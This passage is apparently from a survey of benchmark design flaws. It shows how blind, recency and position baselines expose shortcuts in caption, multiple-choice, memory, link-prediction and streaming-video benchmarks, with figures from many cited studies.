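Where the wrong caption is the true one with something added, choosing the caption with the higher total likelihood under LLaMA2 gets over 90% right, largely because this favors the shorter caption. Choosing the caption with the higher likelihood per token gets only 16.3% right, but this also exposes a usable clue. Since there are only two captions, choosing the one with the lower likelihood per token would get 83.7% right.

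The last row shows a model trained to describe pictures and then fine-tuned on COCO, the photo collection that supplies most of SugarCrepe's true captions. Even without the picture, it beats CLIP by 9.5 points. The best blind rule also beats CLIP on two other benchmarks, by 1.4 points on VALSE and 7.6 on VL-Checklist.

CLIP does best on replaced objects, where the blind rules do worst, so it presumably uses the picture there. The blind scores don't show that CLIP itself takes the shortcut, but they are more of a problem for later systems, which could gain ten points by learning what COCO captions sound like.

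SugarCrepe's filter failed because it removed only what its own models could detect. The grammar model used for filtering averages 52.7 on the finished benchmark, close to chance, but another model from the same family gets 68.5 and Flan-T5-XL gets 79.5. Udandarao and colleagues recommend presenting two pictures with two captions, each true of only one picture. A rule that ignores the pictures chooses the same caption both times, so it can't get both right.

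### Wrong answers taken from a pool

A generator can instead collect wrong answers from existing material, but older work on reading and on networks shows how this can go wrong. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop, a dataset whose questions are meant to require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. For example, one question asks which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The generator follows links from the article on the gardens until it reaches countries. The articles it passes through become the reading material, and the countries it reaches become the answer options.

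Some articles often appear with the same correct answer. If the article on London is present, the answer is probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A simple rule is to choose the option that was correct most often in the training data when a given article was present. This rule scored 74.6% without using the question or the contents of the articles.

Welbl and colleagues responded by discarding every example that contained an article-answer pair with a count above 20. The rule's score fell to 36.7%, still about three times the score of random choice, and the training set shrank from 527,773 examples to 43,738. They also replaced the option names with placeholders that change from one example to the next, which keeps every example. On this masked version, the counting rule scored 7.4%, while BiDAF, a neural network that reads the articles, rose from 42.9% to 54.5%.

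Without the masking, other cues survived the filter. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model on WikiHop's questions and options with no articles. It scored 59.7%, while three published systems that read the articles scored 56.0% to 64.8%. In one example, the question is about a person's employer, and only one option is an organisation. They also tested HotpotQA, where systems normally pick the answer out of the text. They made it multiple-choice by adding nine names, drawn at random from the documents, to the correct answer. The model without documents scored 68.0%, and two models with them scored 70.0% and 68.8%. Adding more random names lowered all the scores but left the model without documents about level with the others.

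Random wrong answers cause the same problem in link prediction, where a system forecasts which pairs in a changing network will connect next, such as which airports will have a flight between them. Half the test pairs are real connections. The other half usually keep a real connection's starting point and time but have a randomly chosen destination. Most possible pairs never connect, so a random pair has rarely occurred before, while many real connections are repeats.

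*Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022) exploited this with EdgeBank, a method that predicts a link if the pair has been linked before and no link otherwise. The paper measured performance by AU-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a random real pair above a random false one (counting ties as half), so random guessing scores 0.5. EdgeBank scored 0.95 on a network of Reddit posts and 0.90 on flights. On LastFM, a record of which songs people listened to, it scored 0.84, higher than four of five neural networks.

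They then drew the false pairs from those that had connected earlier but were not connected at the time in question. EdgeBank's scores fell to 0.51, 0.47 and 0.50 on the same three networks. CAWN, the best neural network on LastFM under the old test, dropped from 0.97 to 0.40 on that dataset. But the harder test favoured another trivial baseline, a version of EdgeBank that remembers only recent pairs. It had the best score on flights, at 0.71, and reached 0.81 on a network of trade between countries, where no neural network exceeded 0.61.

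Both ideas are still in use. *Base3* (2025) counts EdgeBank among the simple methods that compete with trained ones, but notes that it can't predict a pair that hasn't appeared before. *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (2026) tests with false pairs chosen at random, from pairs that connected earlier, and from pairs that first connect during the test period.

### Options written by language models

Many recent benchmarks use a language model to write the wrong options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among the options without seeing the question, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

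| Benchmark | Source of the wrong options | Chance | Options only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | human exams | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | human exams, extended by GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | experts assisted by language models | 10% | 34% |

The score was 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote the questions and all the options. The benchmarks also differ in their questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the options, but the direction is consistent.

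Machine-written options could have this effect if a classifier can recognise them. Suppose an MMLU-Pro question has four options from the original exam and six from GPT-4 Turbo. A classifier that recognised all six could discard them, guess among the other four and score 25%. If it did as well on those four as the classifier did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the measured 41%. This doesn't prove that the classifier works this way, but it is plausible because *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options from different language models resembled one another and mostly did not resemble those written by people.

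A reader can spot some of these cues. In an MMLU-Pro biology question, the correct option lists six cell components and most of the others list three. In a question on entropy, nine options carry the unit J/K and the correct one is "0" with no unit. But Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model learned much of what it used from the benchmark itself.

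Extra options can also make a test harder for the wrong reason. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check questions against a rubric for exam writers. It flagged implausible wrong options in 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, and more than one correct option in 10% and 22% respectively. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is marked wrong.

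Filtering has worked no better here than it did for captions. GoldenSwag is a subset of the benchmark HellaSwag, chosen partly to be harder for models given only the answer options. An untrained model does score lower on it, but a classifier that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Human writers leave cues as well, and stronger models find more of them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 38.3% when shown only the options. Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and removed the questions it answered correctly five or more times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that remained, while GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored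 51.5%.

Having a model rewrite the wrong options lowered the blind score to 16.8%, which Ovcharov considers as exploitable as a score above chance. That claim seems too strong for a four-option test, where chance is 25%, because someone who avoided the blind answer and guessed among the other three would score only about 28%.

### Inferring the question from the options

GPT-5.6's 51.5% may reflect legal knowledge, since the options in the judges' examination are complete legal statements and a model can look for the true one without seeing the question. For example, one question offers "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions" as things a child may carry out alone, and only the first matches the wording of the Civil Code. On LEXam, another set of legal questions, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question, and Ovcharov found blind scores at chance.

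Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model given only the answer options may work out the question and then answer it, which takes some knowledge and reasoning. They gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They also read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more of them recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. In traces that guessed the question, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

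The gap is consistent with the model reaching the right answer by guessing the question, but the model could also have chosen the answer first. A model that has picked the right option from a cue will tend to generate a question that the option answers, and such a question is more likely to resemble the real one. The traces passed several standard checks of whether they reflect the model's decision, but none of these checks determines whether the guessed question or the answer came first.

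The 2026 audit by Balepur and colleagues measures this by counting a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly without seeing it and fail to reconstruct it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this lowers the share of questions with a shortcut from 83% to 6%. The drop probably overstates how much of the models' success comes from reasoning, because the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions on the web, and a model may have memorized a question it appears to infer. Chandak and colleagues also got about 83% on a newer two-option version of TruthfulQA by training on the options alone. DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model that probably doesn't reconstruct the questions, did about as well.

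On tests of general knowledge, an options-only score reflects both cues in the options and real ability. Reading the traces or retraining a weak model can help separate the two. As with question-only scores, the result is easier to interpret when a memory benchmark is about invented people. A model that sees the options Lisbon, Porto, Braga and Faro can infer that the question is about where somebody lives, but it can't use general knowledge to pick the right city.

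## Tasks where the newest statement is the answer

When a question is about the current state of something, the answer tends to be near the end of the history. A recency baseline relies on this pattern. It has two forms, and the simpler one does not use the question's topic.

### A window and a last-write rule

The window form gives a model the latest material and nothing else, such as the last ten messages or the last four frames of a video. The last-write rule looks for the newest statement about the thing asked:

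1. Parse each statement into a subject, a relation and a value.
2. For each pair of subject and relation, keep only the latest value.
3. Find the subject and relation that the question names, and look up the value.
4. If the question needs a chain of facts, treat that value as the next subject and repeat.

Suppose a history contains five statements, in this order: Ana works for Orla Foods; Orla Foods is based in Porto; Ana works for Tamsin Press; Tamsin Press is based in Leeds; Orla Foods is based in Ghent. The last-write rule finds the city where Ana's employer is based by looking up her latest employer, Tamsin Press, and then that company's latest city, Leeds. A window of the last two statements contains both Leeds and Ghent, but nothing that connects Ana to either city.

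When a generator revises facts in order and then asks for the current value, as in the home-city test, the last-write rule can answer the question. FactConsolidation, a dataset in the MemoryAgentBench benchmark that Hu, Wang and McAuley released in 2025, follows this pattern. It contains numbered lists of facts in which many facts appear twice with different values, and the newer version has the larger number. The prompt explains this numbering and tells the model to resolve conflicts by finding the newest fact. Many replacements are false in the real world (the capital of France becomes Harare), so answering from general knowledge gives the old value. Hu, Wang and McAuley present the questions as a test of "selective forgetting".

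### The last-write rule on MemoryAgentBench

Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote the rule as a program with no learned parts and ran it on all 800 questions. The questions cover only four lists of facts, which have 455, 2,310, 4,580 and 18,332 statements and are called 6K, 32K, 64K and 262K after their approximate lengths in tokens. Each list has 100 single-hop questions, which need one fact, and 100 multi-hop questions, which need a chain of facts. The program uses 35 sentence patterns to recognise statements. It finds names that appear word for word in the question, follows chains of up to six facts from them, and picks the chain that best fits a fixed table of cue words. If no chain fits, it abstains, which counts as wrong.

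A program like this could easily become tuned to the questions it is tested on, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed it on the 6K list alone, recorded a fingerprint of the code, and ran it unchanged on the other three lists. Its patterns still recognised 98.6% of the statements in those lists. Freezing the code guards against tuning to particular questions, but the program could still be tuned to the generator, because all four lists use the same sentence templates.

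| Questions | 6K (development) | 32K | 64K | 262K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop | 100% | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| Multi-hop | 95% | 62% | 73% | 36% |

The program answered 642 of 800 questions correctly (80.25%) and scored 74.5% on the three held-out lists. Because the questions come from only four lists, the overall score is less certain than it would be with 800 independent questions. Resampling whole lists gives a range from 67% to 93%.

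As a control, Pakhomov and Nijkamp kept the first value of each fact instead of the last. The program then lost 526 of its 642 correct answers, including all 266 on multi-hop questions. Nearly all of the remaining 116 were about facts that never changed. The questions therefore depend on replacing old values, and doing so is enough to answer most of them.

On the 262K list, no system in the benchmark's original results table got above 60% on single-hop questions or 7% on multi-hop questions. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that the builders added in a later version, got 78% and 28%, and the program got 88% and 36%. The comparison isn't fair, because the program has patterns made for these exact sentences and the memory systems receive the list in chunks. But the program's scores show that the difficulty of the reasoning can't explain a low score on this test.

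### Gold answers that break the rule

The program failed on 158 questions. For 78 of them, the latest facts do lead to the gold answer, but the program made a wrong step or abstained. Most of these failures are probably the program's fault. Another 13 questions depend on a sentence that its patterns don't cover, such as "The head coach of X is Y".

The remaining 67 are more troubling because their gold answers can be reached only if the replaced statements are put back. One question asks for the capital of the country where footballer Rogério Ceni's sport originated, and the chain of facts leads to India. Statement 158 gives India's capital as New Delhi, and statement 341 gives it as Grosseto. Under the prompt's rule the answer is Grosseto, but the gold answer is New Delhi.

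Putting old statements back creates many new chains, so some gold answers would become reachable by chance. To measure this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp started from the same names and looked for the gold answers to other questions. They could reach about 25% of those, compared with all 67 of the questions' own answers. They don't call the 67 gold answers wrong, because the classification depends on their parser. If the classification is right, though, a system that followed the instructions perfectly would score about 92% overall, and about 66% on the multi-hop questions for the 262K list, which account for 34 of the 67. The problem probably comes from MQuAKE, the older dataset of edited facts from which FactConsolidation derives. Its documentation warns that edits can conflict when many apply at once.

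Pakhomov and Nijkamp then ran three systems on the same questions. Two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the whole list. The third system, an approximate copy of the benchmark's own BM25 agent, retrieved ten chunks of text and passed them to GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

| Type of question | Number | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | BM25 agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
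| Rule answers correctly | 642 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| Gold reachable, program missed it | 78 | 52.6% | 59.0% | 12.8% |
| Gold needs a replaced statement | 67 | 10.4% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Sentence outside the patterns | 13 | 61.5% | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| All | 800 | 75.0% | 74.1% | 35.6% |

Following the rule accounts for only some of the marks that models lost in the third row. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the last-write answer to 17 of the 67 questions, the gold answer to 7, and something else to the other 43, so perhaps 17 of its 200 errors are correct by the prompt's rule. It gave the last-write answer to all four such questions on the shortest list, but to only 2 of 37 on the longest.

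List length explains much of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99% of single-hop and 90% of multi-hop questions right on the 6K list, but 65% and 9% on the 262K list. On that longer list's multi-hop questions, it got 4 of the 36 that the rule solves and 1 of the 34 whose gold answers need a replaced statement, so the two groups hardly differ. Losing track of a fact among 18,332 is a real weakness, but it is odd to call a test of it "forgetting".

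Newer models might do much better on the long list. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were considered before Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was the first model whose projected cost fitted a preset budget. A stronger model would still be scored against the same 67 gold answers.

### An old value next to the new one

For 496 of the 800 questions, the BM25 agent retrieved every statement the rule used, but it answered only 53% of those questions correctly. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, October 2026) examines what goes wrong after retrieval. It tests Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on the 100 single-hop questions for the 6K list. A later statement had replaced an older one for 74 of these questions, and the fact never changed for the other 26.

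| Given to the model | All 100 | Fact replaced (74) | Fact unchanged (26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Full history | 37 | 11 | 26 |
| BM25, up to 64 tokens | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| BM25, up to 128 tokens | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| BM25, up to 256 tokens | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| BM25, up to 512 tokens | 32 | 9 | 23 |

The last-write program gets all 100 right, so the recency rule alone is enough to solve the test. The question-only baseline doesn't reveal this flaw. Without the history, the model answered 19 questions correctly, all about facts that never changed, where general knowledge can be enough. It answered none of the 74 questions about replaced facts, so a builder who had run only this baseline would have been reassured by the table.

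Retrieval returned the newest statement for every question at every budget, so missing evidence doesn't explain the fall from 45 to 32. To test the effect of the old statement directly, Poikarayil and colleagues gave the models the newest statement and three unrelated ones for each of the 74 questions, then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74 correct answers to 33, and Qwen3-14B, a larger model from 2025, fell from 74 to 65. All 50 new errors were stale answers, meaning values that had been correct but were later replaced. The prompt had told both models that higher numbers replace lower ones.

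The result is clear for these two models, but its cause is uncertain. The outdated value is usually true in the real world, so a model that answers "Paris" when the newest statement makes Harare the capital of France may be failing to use the order of the statements or falling back on what it learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that unfamiliar names or a reversed order would help distinguish these explanations. A lookup program has no general knowledge to override, so it has an advantage unrelated to memory.

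The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. With an earlier version that encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure, Qwen2.5-7B got 28 of the 74 right even when it saw only the newest statement. On the 32K list, retrieving more text again lowered its score, from 69 to 58.

### How much a memory system adds

If a task only requires finding the newest value, a memory system should have to beat a store that just records the order. Qin and Lu (2026) ran this comparison in *Memory of Memory*. Their system, P-Mem, decides which value is current as each fact arrives and keeps the old values linked to it. All the systems below except the last-write program use the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The program's scores come from Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who developed it on the 6K list.

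| System | Single-hop (6K / 64K / 262K) | Multi-hop (6K / 64K / 262K) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain store of facts | 71 / 72 / 86 | 17 / 12 / 9 |
| Same store with order numbers | 94 / 94 / 90 | 14 / 10 / 8 |
| P-Mem, one lookup | 95 / 95 / 88 | 41 / 21 / 11 |
| P-Mem, repeated lookups | 96 / 94 / 87 | 53 / 37 / 29 |
| Last-write program | 100 / 93 / 88 | 95 / 73 / 36 |

P-Mem's single lookup seems to add more than 20 points over the plain store on single-hop questions for the two shorter lists. Numbering the facts in the plain store removes almost all of that lead, as Qin and Lu acknowledge. The multi-hop advantage is more convincing. With the same number of retrieved items, P-Mem gets 41% on the shortest list and the numbered store gets 14%, presumably because the numbered store leaves the model to choose between old and new values at every step. On the longest list, P-Mem's lead of 11%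 to 8% is within the noise.

Others have had similar results from taking the decision away from the language model. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) cites work by Reddy and Challaram in which choosing the highest-numbered fact raised accuracy on FactConsolidation by 10.8 points.

The rule works this well only because the templates make parsing trivial. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, had a language model extract the relevant facts and then kept only the highest-numbered one about each thing. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 36% to 80% on the 6K single-hop questions. On multi-hop questions it lowered accuracy from 9% to 4%, because the model often grouped different relations together and the rule then discarded facts that were still needed. Splitting each question into steps before extracting the facts raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, but Vinayaka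 had adjusted the prompt on these same questions. With the prompts frozen, accuracy on new questions from the 32K list went from 20% to 23%, which could be chance. The extraction step had found the evidence for only 26 of the 100 answers.

In ordinary conversation, even the first step can fail. Qin and Lu also tried P-Mem on the 78 questions about changed facts in LongMemEval, a benchmark of chat histories. Committing to a current value as each message arrived gave 52.6% accuracy, while retrieving the relevant messages gave 69.2%. The extraction missed some updates that were mentioned only in passing. A larger extraction model caught more of them, but it spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 separate entries because the same attribute often appeared under different names. FactConsolidation's fixed templates largely avoid this problem.

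### The last four frames of a video

The window form of the baseline has also done well on OVO-Bench and StreamingBench, which are built from real videos rather than generated by a program. In both, a model watches each video as it plays and answers questions about what it has seen so far. The check still applies because it depends only on when the evidence appears relative to the question, and people can write questions about the present moment as easily as a program can.

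*A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) introduces SimpleStream, which gives an ordinary vision-language model only the question and the most recent frames, sampled at one per second. It has no memory and needs no extra training. With four frames, it scored 67.7% on OVO-Bench, while HERMES, the best published streaming system in the paper's comparison, scored 59.2%.

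Part of this gap comes from the underlying model. SimpleStream's best result uses Qwen3-VL-8B, while HERMES uses the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the older model, SimpleStream scores 65.1%, which cuts its lead from 8.5 points to 5.9. On StreamingBench, with both using the older model, HERMES is slightly ahead, at 79.4% to SimpleStream's best of 79.1%. Still, SimpleStream comes strikingly close for a system with no memory, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores only 52.3% on OVO-Bench when it processes the video from the start.

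Showing the model more of the past helps with some questions and hurts with others. These are the OVO-Bench scores for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Recent frames | Questions about the present scene | Questions about earlier events | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79.3 | 53.5 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 81.4 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 8 | 79.9 | 54.9 | 67.4 |
| 16 | 77.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |

The best window varies by model. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B does best with 16 frames. Shen and colleagues also added the five earlier clips most similar to the question. This raised scores on the two tasks that depend most on memory, recalling episodes and identifying sequences of actions, by 7.1 and 6.1 points. But scores fell by 9.2 points on object recognition and 8.1 on reading text, and the overall score dropped from 66.0% to 63.7%.

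Because the average mixes these effects, Shen and colleagues measure them separately:

ΔP = (method's score on the present scene) − (SimpleStream's)

ΔM = (method's mean score on the two memory tasks) − (SimpleStream's)

StreamForest, which organises past events in a tree, gains 8.9 points on memory and loses 13.8 on perception compared with SimpleStream using two frames on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. HERMES gains 2.4 and loses 6.0. Against the four-frame version on the same model, however, StreamForest's memory gain falls to about 4 points and HERMES's becomes a loss of about 2.

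Shen and colleagues attribute SimpleStream's success partly to the way OVO-Bench weights its tasks. Six of the 12 tasks are about the present scene and only three are about the past, so an average over tasks rewards a clear view of the latest frames. One of those three, hallucination detection, mainly tests whether a model resists misleading questions, not whether it remembers. However, SimpleStream's 67.7% is the mean of two category scores, not an average over tasks. Weighting the nine tasks in those categories equally would widen its lead over HERMES from 8.5 points to 9.8. Even in the published average, though, the two memory tasks make up only a third of the total. On those two tasks, SimpleStream's best configuration averages 55.0%, about the same as HERMES and well below StreamForest's 61.9%.

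*StreamScout* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that does beat SimpleStream. The system keeps a running text summary of the video, looks at four recent frames first, and requests older ones only if it needs them. On Qwen3-VL-8B it scores 69.7% without extra training and 76.6% with it. The paper doesn't compare these scores with SimpleStream's, and it averages over questions instead of categories. Averaged over categories, as SimpleStream's score is, they are about 69.3% and 77.7%, compared with 67.7% for SimpleStream.

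| System on Qwen3-VL-8B | Present scene | Two memory tasks | Hallucination detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleStream, 4 frames | 81.4 | 55.0 | 52.1 |
| StreamScout, untrained | 78.5 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| StreamScout, trained | 79.8 | 64.1 | 98.4 |

The trained version leads SimpleStream by 10 points, of which 7.7 come from hallucination detection. It scores 98.4% on that task but only 64.1% on the memory tasks, which suggests that the hallucination answers follow some pattern that is easy to learn, though the paper doesn't test this. The 9-point gain on the memory tasks is better evidence that looking further back helps, and the score on the present scene drops by only 1.5 points. Most of the performance still comes from recent frames. The untrained system scores 66.4% with only the text summary and the four latest frames, compared with 69.7% in full.

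### Is the correct rule a shortcut?

An obvious objection is that a program that picks the newest fact in FactConsolidation is following the prompt, which says that the newest fact wins. *MemTxn* (2026), which describes a memory system with its own newest-wins rule, acknowledges that the rule does not establish what is true and only applies the order that the benchmark or application has declared decisive. For a delivery address, the newest statement is usually the one the user wants applied.

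The objection is right that the last-write rule is a valid solution to FactConsolidation, and a system that uses it deserves its score. Whether the rule is also a shortcut depends on what people take the score to measure. If it measures the ability to find the highest-numbered statement about a fact in a long list, the program has that ability. But someone who chose a memory system because of the label "selective forgetting" would also expect it to cope when a user withdraws a correction, when two sources disagree, or when an event makes an old fact false without anyone saying so. The program can do none of these things and still scores 80%, so a score of 80% is no evidence that another system can.

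There is direct evidence that a system can have some of these abilities and lack others. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, an update moves an object to a new place, and a later message says the update was a mistake without repeating the original place. A store that deletes replaced values gets 0% of these cases right, while P-Mem, which keeps them, is right every time it had recorded the mistaken update. In another test, two reports put the object in different places, and nothing indicates which to trust. A last-write store returns the later one with full confidence and is right about half the time. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) has 541 cases of unresolved conflict and, for some of them, treats strict recency as a baseline rather than the solution.

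Vinayaka tested Mem0, a memory system that updates and deletes facts as they arrive, on 17 questions of each of six types. Mem0 got 94% right on a type that includes questions about the past, 59% on simple replacements and 35% on facts that had expired. These figures are rough because each type had so few questions, but a single score for "forgetting" would hide differences this large.

Facts that lapse without an explicit replacement are hard even for strong models. *STALE* (2026) tests these implicit conflicts, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. Recognising that a fact is out of date also doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. On one type of conflict, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% when asked directly about the outdated fact, but 39% when it had to use the new information in a realistic task. StateMemBench, another 2026 benchmark, includes traps for systems that always trust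 the most recent statement.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's finding that none of the multi-hop failures needed anything beyond the last-write rule is weak evidence of what FactConsolidation measures. Their labelling scheme counted a failure as needing more only if its gold answer was missing from the list, which was never the case. The scores are better evidence. A one-step lookup solves 94% of the single-hop questions, so a high score on them requires only that lookup.

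A low score can still be informative. Any memory system needs to be able to pick the newer value, but Qwen2.5-7B picked the old one 41 times out of 74, even when given four short statements and told that the higher-numbered statement takes precedence. FactConsolidation is useful for finding such failures, but only after excluding the questions whose gold answers break that rule.

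## Tasks where place in the sequence gives the answer

A position rule returns whatever is in a certain place, such as the last message in a history or the second option in a list, regardless of its content. The last-write rule does depend on content, because it has to find the statements about the thing asked. A window of recent messages uses both position and content, because it selects messages by position and a model then reads them.

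### Write order and event time

Write order is the order in which statements enter the store. Event time is the date of the event a statement describes. Suppose a generator draws five dated moves between depots for a fictional delivery van, sorts them by date and writes a statement for each.

| Event date | The van moves to | Place in date order | Place after a shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
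| 3 January | Dock Street | 1 | 3 |
| 14 February | Mill Lane | 2 | 5 |
| 2 April | Harbour Road | 3 | 1 |
| 19 June | Station Yard | 4 | 4 |
| 8 September | Chapel Row | 5 | 2 |

When the lines are in date order, a system can use their position instead of their dates. Even if it can't interpret dates, it can say where the van is now (the last line), where it was before Station Yard (the line above) and whether it reached Mill Lane before Harbour Road (the higher line came first). The only questions it can't answer are those that need the dates themselves, such as where the van was on 1 May.

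As in the home-city test, shuffling the lines makes the two rules give different answers. The last line is now Mill Lane, but the latest date still belongs to Chapel Row. The line above Station Yard is now Dock Street, but the right answer is Harbour Road. The five depots make ten before-and-after pairs, and answering by position gets four of them right in this order. Over all possible shuffles it would average five, the same as tossing a coin.

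A full shuffle is rather artificial, since real messages mostly arrive in order and arrival order is a sensible default for a system to use. A builder could instead add late reports, such as an October message that mentions a forgotten move in February. But a few late reports may not be enough to stop arrival order from giving away the answer. On V142, Pan's cleanest synthetic benchmark, ranking by write order put the right statement first for 70.9% of undated questions, compared with 73.6% for ranking by event time.

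Shuffling can also test a memory system. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) describes a system that organises a conversation into a tree in time order. Swapping 30% of randomly chosen pairs of turns before building the tree reduced this system's performance much more than that of a system that groups turns by similarity. The paper concludes that temporal order contributes to performance. But a system that relied purely on position would also perform worse after the swaps, and swapping turns also separates questions from their replies.

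Changing only the dates is a better test of whether a system uses event time. *Engram Injection* (2026), a study of dated facts stored in a model's parameters, includes controls of this kind. One permutes the timestamps, another stops the clock that supplies the current time, and a third gives the model the order of the facts without the time-related part of the training.

Some benchmarks seem fairly safe from rules that use time alone. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports that on LongMemEval, retrieval from time information alone reaches a Recall@3 of 6.4%, compared with 85.2% for retrieval from event descriptions. Always returning the last message is a different rule, so a builder should still try it.

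### Five baselines

Each of these position baselines takes a few lines of code, except the last, which may require training a policy.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a high score indicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First item | The opening sentence, message or option | Answers or evidence bunched at the start |
| Last item | The closing sentence, message or option | Questions that need only the end of the material |
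| Most frequent slot | The place that most often held the gold answer in other questions | A generator that favours certain places |
| Write order | Place in the store, wherever a question calls for dates | Events written in date order |
| Time step alone | The number of the current step | A task that unfolds the same way every time |

If a history covers several topics, the write-order baseline has to use content to select the statements about the van, but not to rank them. The most frequent slot should come from training data or other folds, not from the questions it will be used to answer.

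The questions that a baseline gets wrong are a useful subset to test on, but they may not all be hard. In Pan's test of replaced facts, the position rule got 37 groups wrong. A ready-made model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another got 25 of those right with no training on the task. Pan's trained model got 93.3% of the remaining 12 right on average, which is impressive but rests on very few cases.

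### Skewed answer slots and evidence positions

Language models that write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in certain slots. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, tested ten language models and five models that also take pictures. Llama models tended to favour A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C. Nearly all of them underused D. One of the paper's measures of skew adds up how far each slot's share p_i is from a quarter:

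B = Σ_i |p_i − 1/4|.

Half of B is the share of answers that would have to move to another slot for all four slots to hold equal shares. On questions about school subjects, B was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a third of its answers would have to move. If all the surplus is in the second and third slots, those two hold 83% of the answers. Always choosing the fuller of them would then score at least 41%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Mistral-7B, an older and much smaller model, had the least skew, with a B of 0.23.

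Asking the models to balance the letters helped, especially with larger models and those that reason before answering, but smaller models still struggled. Removing the letters made the imbalance worse, because the correct answer then shifted towards first place. Even when the letters are balanced, the wording of a question may hint at the correct answer's slot. With the balancing instruction in place, Tang and colleagues could still predict the slot better than chance from a model's internal activations at the end of the question, before the model had written any options. Shuffling the options afterwards with a program would break any such link and doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

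Scoring can also guard against a model's preference for one answer slot. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?*, Karch, Engel and colleagues (2025) had language models write four-option questions about doctoral theses, Wikipedia articles and machine-written texts. They asked each question four times, moving the correct answer to a different slot each time, and one of their measures counts a question only if the model gets it right all four times. A model that always picks B is right one time in four, so it gets no credit on that measure.

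In retrieval tests, the place where the evidence appears in a document can give away the answer. Relevant text in MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions, is concentrated near the start of documents, so a system that indexed only the opening lines would have an undeserved advantage.

In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in a generated benchmark. For each document, they drew a position at random and told a language model to base its questions on that position. The model then had to locate the passage that answered each question, and they discarded questions for which it couldn't find exactly one. They also checked that deleting the passage made the document less relevant to the question. When they divided documents into 20 equal parts and counted the passages in each, the passages were spread broadly, with no marked excess at the start.

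Retrieval models have their own position biases. Most of the ten that Zeng and colleagues tested favoured early text, and one, NV-Embed-v2, favoured late text. Models that favour early text would have an advantage on a benchmark with its evidence at the start.

### The last of twenty sentences

A well-known early result for the last-item baseline comes from the Children's Book Test (2016). Each question takes 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book and removes a word from the final one. A model reads the other 20 and picks the missing word from ten candidates. Real authors wrote the text, but a program makes the questions. Kaushik and Lipton compared a memory network that had all 20 sentences with one that had only the last of those 20.

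| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The network given one sentence did about as well on names and better on prepositions, but worse on verbs and clearly worse on common nouns. Kaushik and Lipton recommend measuring how much context a model needs, since a long passage can make a task look harder than it is.

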